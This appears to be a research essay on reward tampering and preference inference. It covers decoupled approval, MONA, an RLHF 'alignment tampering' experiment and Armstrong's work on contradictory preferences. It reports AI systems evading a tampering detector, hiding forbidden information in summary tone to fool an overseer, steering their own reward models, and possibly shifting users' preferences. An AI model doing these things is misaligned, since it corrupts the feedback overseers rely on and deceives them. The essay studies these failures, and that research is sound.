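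The detector didn't help. It worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, that agent tampered without being caught.

The guarantee assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. This holds if a button or the rater's good mood raises every rating equally. It fails if an action raises the feedback only for queries about itself, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. It also fails if a query's wording biases the answer, so decoupled approval offers no guarantee against leading questions. Uesato and colleagues call the assumption too strong for many real settings but suspect that weaker conditions would be enough.

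Decoupling also makes the supervisor's task harder, because they have to judge an action that the agent didn't take and imagine what would have followed.

### Later work on the same incentives

Several later papers develop the idea of removing a system's incentive to influence people without having to detect the influence. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) argues that users should rate individual actions instead of their overall satisfaction. An action could still change what the user will want later, but the change wouldn't affect that action's reward, so training wouldn't encourage such changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a similar approach for anything that an agent could easily harm on purpose but is unlikely to harm by accident, and gives users' preferences as a typical case. It notes that proving accidental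 harm unlikely is an open problem.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on language models. It trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. In one test, a model first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively. The model trained with MONA didn't do this.

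Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's judgment with the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, a setup they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The model being trained again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone affected the frozen copy's decisions. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer beforehand, not how it turns out. The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate.

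MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to make the overseer think well of its current step. It can't prevent a chatbot from flattering a rater within a single reply, and most preference learning for chatbots uses single replies.

In RLHF, a model can influence its own reward function without choosing any questions, because raters compare replies the model wrote. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model they had trained to behave suspiciously. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half the model's replies were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the replies by helpfulness and harmlessness.

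| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs in which only the preferred reply mentioned "AI" | 41% |
| Pairs in which only the rejected reply did | 0.1% |
| How often GPT-4.1 preferred the reply without "AI" when the content was similar | 79% |
| How often the fitted reward model preferred the reply with "AI" when the content was similar | 77% |
| Replies mentioning "AI" before reinforcement learning | 19% |
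| Replies mentioning "AI" afterwards | 100% |

Other things being equal, the judge slightly favored replies without the keyword, but the reward model learned to score replies with it higher. The judge's answers weren't wrong, because the good replies deserved to win. However, the comparisons didn't record why they won. Human raters showed the same pattern, favoring the reply with the keyword in 36% of pairs and the reply without it in 1%. When models were trained to combine good replies with brand promotion, sexism or talk of self-preservation, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 16 replies amplified these behaviors too.

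In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the expected reward function depended on the policy that wrote the replies. If the model's good and poor replies had mentioned "AI" equally often, the reward function would have been different, even with the same judge. When Hahm and colleagues made replies with and without the keyword about equally good, the keyword didn't become more common.

However, they built the link between quality and keyword themselves and leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. The model also didn't adopt this behavior to raise its later reward, so the experiment shows that a model can steer its learning process, but not that it has learned to do so deliberately.

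Collecting new comparisons from the updated model eventually helped. Once nearly all the model's replies mentioned "AI", the word no longer distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones, and by the fifth round the reward model had largely stopped rewarding it. But the quality of the replies also improved more slowly in that round.

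## Building one reward function from contradictory answers

In a preference reversal, a rater picks reply A over reply B but gives B the higher score. Anyone fitting one reward function to both answers has to decide which answer, if either, was a mistake. They do this by building an assumption into the response model, for example that raters usually pick the option they want more.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system can learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns R into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy for every possible situation.

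At least five pairs fit the rater's two answers.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Higher for A | Chooses well but scores badly |
| Higher for B | Scores well but chooses badly |
| Zero for everything | Gives these answers whatever the reward function is |
| 1 for giving each of these answers, 0 for any other | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for giving each of these answers, 0 for any other | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

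The last two rows show a general pattern. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner by −p(R) = p(−R), which gives −p(−R) = p(R). So whenever a rational person with one reward function fits the behavior, an anti-rational person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it fits equally well.

The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity if we multiply the difference in reward by a reliability β. The rater picks A 88% of the time if β is 1 and A is worth 2 points more than B, but also if β is −1 and A is worth 2 points less. Designers sensibly assume that β is positive, which rules out the second reading, but no rater's answers support this assumption.

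### Why more answers don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already knows the rater's whole policy, so it can predict the rater's answer to every possible query, in every wording and order, and has nothing left to observe.

Asking the rater which of the two answers was the mistake would not show the learner which reward function is right. The reply is also behavior, and every pair of planner and reward function that fits the rater's whole policy already predicts it. Under the anti-rational reading, the rater fails to say what they want in this reply too.

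Any reward function fits any behavior π, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

This can make it impossible to help safely. Suppose a system must turn left or right and knows that one direction is worth 1 point to the person and the other −1, but not which is which. Either choice could turn out 2 points worse than the alternative. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average compared with the better choice, whichever direction that is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier, more general theorem that if any reward function is possible, no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible loss.

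The same ambiguity arises when a system influences people's choices. Suppose someone buys a product only after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may be rational and want the product once they have seen the advertisement, or they may never have wanted it and the advertisement overrode their judgment. Both explanations predict the same purchases, but under the first, the system helped the person by showing them the advertisement.

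### Why simplicity may not help either

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table, extended to cover all of the person's behavior, so these pairs are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes very little code, so a sensible pair and its opposite have similar complexity. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because a language could be designed so that the right pair is a single character.

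The other half of the argument is that a pair people would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this, with mostly qualitative support. Unlike the degenerate pairs, a reasonable pair has to specify how large each bias is, including how it varies between goods. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so choosing one reasonable pair takes further information.

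### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is the weakest step. A pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. If people pursue goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program for the policy may first compute the goals and the planner. The degenerate pairs would have to contain that program plus a little more, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest.

Armstrong answers that a reasonable pair also specifies which actions are mistakes. This is extra information unless a short program can extract it from the policy, and nobody has found one. This failure is some evidence for the conjecture, but many things have short programs that people have failed to find.

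Another reply is that the same argument would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. A degenerate theory could start with an empty universe and have a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

A physicist who wants predictions can use any theory that gives the right ones. A system meant to help someone needs the split between planner and reward function, because negating both leaves the predicted behavior the same but reverses the recommended actions. Physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions to work out what would have happened otherwise, but they can often run an experiment to check. Experiments on a person's behavior can't check the split between planner and reward function, because the policy already includes what the person would do in every experiment.

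Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair with zero reward for everything is about as fast to run as the policy itself.

A more promising reply is to examine the person's reasoning. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She might want money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead to the same call. Inspecting her reasoning could show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if we know what the parts of her reasoning represent.

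People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as approximately rational or which goals are likely. They hope a few such assumptions would let a system infer the rest from data.

It is hard to find assumptions that are both strong enough and true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method assumes that people follow the logit formula perfectly. They note that this requires a perfect estimate of the rewards, so the formula doesn't describe people with limited reasoning.

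### Asking each question first

Armstrong's own proposal starts from the explicit normative assumption that a preference is a comparison someone makes within a mental model of the world. He calls it a partial preference because it concerns only a few features of a situation and holds everything else equal, as in "I wish I were rich." Each partial preference has a weight that measures how strongly the person holds it.

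At any moment, people are thinking about very few of their preferences. *One-step hypothetical preferences* therefore defines the rest by what a person would think after a brief prompt, such as an email or a question from a friend. For example, a friend might ask whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The prompt has to be short because a long description could persuade the person instead of revealing their reaction.

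Each prompt also has to be the first in its period, which might be a week. The relevant reaction to question 500 is the one the person would have if nobody had asked the other 499. This definition excludes the effect of earlier questions and the risk that someone answers at random and then defends that answer to stay consistent. But only one question per period can come first, so the system has to estimate most of the reactions.

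The definition doesn't remove the effect of wording. Armstrong expects people to react in contradictory ways when questions are worded differently or asked at different times, and he treats the pattern of contradictions as information. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, he answered "a bit of both".

### A robot with inconsistent preferences

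Armstrong illustrates the next step with a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. Its preferences vary in strength with the wording of the question, so each has a mean weight and a standard deviation. For red cubes, the mean weights are:

- the right bin is better than the wrong bin: 20
- the right bin is better than the floor: 12
- the floor is better than the wrong bin: 12

The last two imply that the right bin is better than the wrong one by 24, but the robot's direct comparison gives 20.

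*toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives a rule for such conflicts. A preference of weight w for outcome H over outcome G is satisfied exactly if H scores w points more than G. The procedure picks the scores U that minimize

Σ w × (U(H) − U(G) − w)²

so stronger preferences count for more. If the floor scores 0, the right bin a and the wrong bin −a, the robot's total is

20(2a − 20)² + 12(a − 12)² + 12(a − 12)²

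which is smallest at a = 10.46. The gap between the bins is then about 20.9, a compromise between 20 and 24. A simpler method would just add up the preferences, but that would treat the direct comparison as a reason to widen the gap, when 20 is a reason to narrow it.

The robot's preferences about blue eggs are weaker by 3 points each. With weights of 17, 9 and 9, the same rule gives 8.60.

The robot also has meta-preferences, which are preferences about its preferences. One, with a weight of 1, is that it should treat cubes and eggs alike. This lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1. Another is that only preferences about bins should matter. This removes some weak preferences about the conveyor belt that brings the objects. A third, about the procedure itself, reduces every weight by its standard deviation, so preferences that depend more on wording count for less.

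| Preferences used | Red cube in the right bin | Blue egg in the right bin |
|---|---|---|
| The original comparisons | 10.46 | 8.60 |
| After the preference for treating both alike | 9.84 | 9.22 |
| After also subtracting standard deviations in full | 9.00 | 8.40 |

None of these changes reverses a preference, because the robot's answers differ in strength but not in direction. Suppose instead that three wordings gave weights of 6, 6 and −3, where the minus sign means the third wording reversed the preference. The mean is 3, but the standard deviation is more than 4. Since the final weight can't be negative, the third rule would set it to zero, and the procedure would ignore the preference. A person who considered the third wording misleading might object.

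### What the procedure can miss

When no preference links two groups of outcomes, the procedure gives both groups the same average score because it has no basis for ranking them. In the robot example, this gave positive value to having blue eggs on part of the conveyor belt, although the robot's only relevant preference was against letting them move along it. The problem lasted until a meta-preference happened to remove it.

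Errors that people don't notice are harder to correct. For example, people have trouble using one scale for things that differ greatly in importance. Suppose three benefits are worth 1, 10 and 100 to someone, who rates them 1, 2 and 3 however the question is worded. The standard deviations are zero, so the procedure treats the ratings as exact. It would count three of the smallest benefit as equal to one of the largest, which is actually worth a hundred of them. No meta-preference would correct this, because the person doesn't know about the error.

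A system could look for such errors in what people do outside surveys. But it would again need a model of mistakes to decide whether the ratings or the other behavior showed what the person wanted.

The robot example also starts with its preferences already listed and weighted. For a real person, finding them may take most of the effort, since the system has to identify the mental model behind each answer and translate that model into the system's own terms. Training a large model to predict people's behavior wouldn't necessarily do this, because it might predict well from details of biology without containing anything that corresponds to a person's values.

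Meta-preferences carry their own risk because people often endorse principles, such as always being consistent, that could have terrible results if a machine applied them literally. Since meta-preferences change the weights of many other preferences, a mistake in one can do more damage than a mistaken answer about a single outcome. Armstrong's safeguard is to include people's strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, and to check the finished reward function against further criteria.

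People may also reject a reward function just because a machine tells them it is theirs. Armstrong suggests involving people in building the function. He also raises the possibility that the AI might subtly shift people's preferences towards the function if it seemed safe. That would bring back the influence that the short, separate questions were meant to prevent.

### Recovering a preference or constructing one

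A system can try to recover a preference that the person held before being asked, or to construct one by a procedure that the person would accept.

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes an extreme version of the first aim. The system tries to learn a utility function that captures what people care about, so that it can pursue their goals better than they can. To test whether this is possible in principle, the proposal allows unlimited computing power and data, including observations of people given false memories in simulated worlds. The paper expresses doubt that this is a good target, because the system still needs a model of human mistakes.

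In the discussion of that proposal, a critic points out that people with different memories may develop different values, so the simulations could reveal someone else's preferences. The author replies that there could still be a best way to rank possible actions, even if people contradict themselves. The system could then aim for that ranking, but would still need a way to recognize it.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues defend a more modest form of recovery. They expect a genuine preference to stay stable over time, survive rewording of the question, predict people's actual choices and fit with their related attitudes. These tests can identify answers that reflect little genuine preference, but identifying the reward function requires a further assumption, because an anti-rational person could pass all four.

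Recovery therefore requires an underlying preference that is consistent enough to find and a correct account of how answers depart from it. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that one such departure, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, usually reflects limited understanding, and it recommends methods of asking that prevent these cycles. The resulting data are consistent partly because the methods don't allow inconsistent answers.

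*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Suppose one reply is more accurate, another is more detailed, and the rater has no view on how much extra detail would make up for a loss of accuracy. If the rater has to choose anyway, their answers may vary without any of them being a mistake. To avoid this, the paper proposes keeping several utilities instead of combining them into one number.

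Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences are constructed. Asking about a preference helps to form it, so a system can't just recover one that existed before the question. They also divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, which can conflict even if someone reports each of them accurately. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea by using a language model that helps people reflect on their values and turns the conversation into a reward model.

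Armstrong also treats the reward function as something to construct. He wants to end up with a single function mainly because he expects it to remain stable if an AI modifies itself, and because one system can pass it to another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the framework behind this approach, including the idea that a utility function describes human choices well and the treatment of preferences as the basis of alignment.

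Construction can use original answers that conflict, but people must judge the procedure consistently enough for their approval to be a reason to use it. Suppose the rater who chose A but scored B higher accepts the rule "trust the direct choice" when asked about factual errors, and "trust the separate scores" when asked about fairness to each reply. The first rule favors A and the second favors B. The system then has to choose between two rules the rater has accepted, and asking which one they prefer is another query whose wording could affect the answer.
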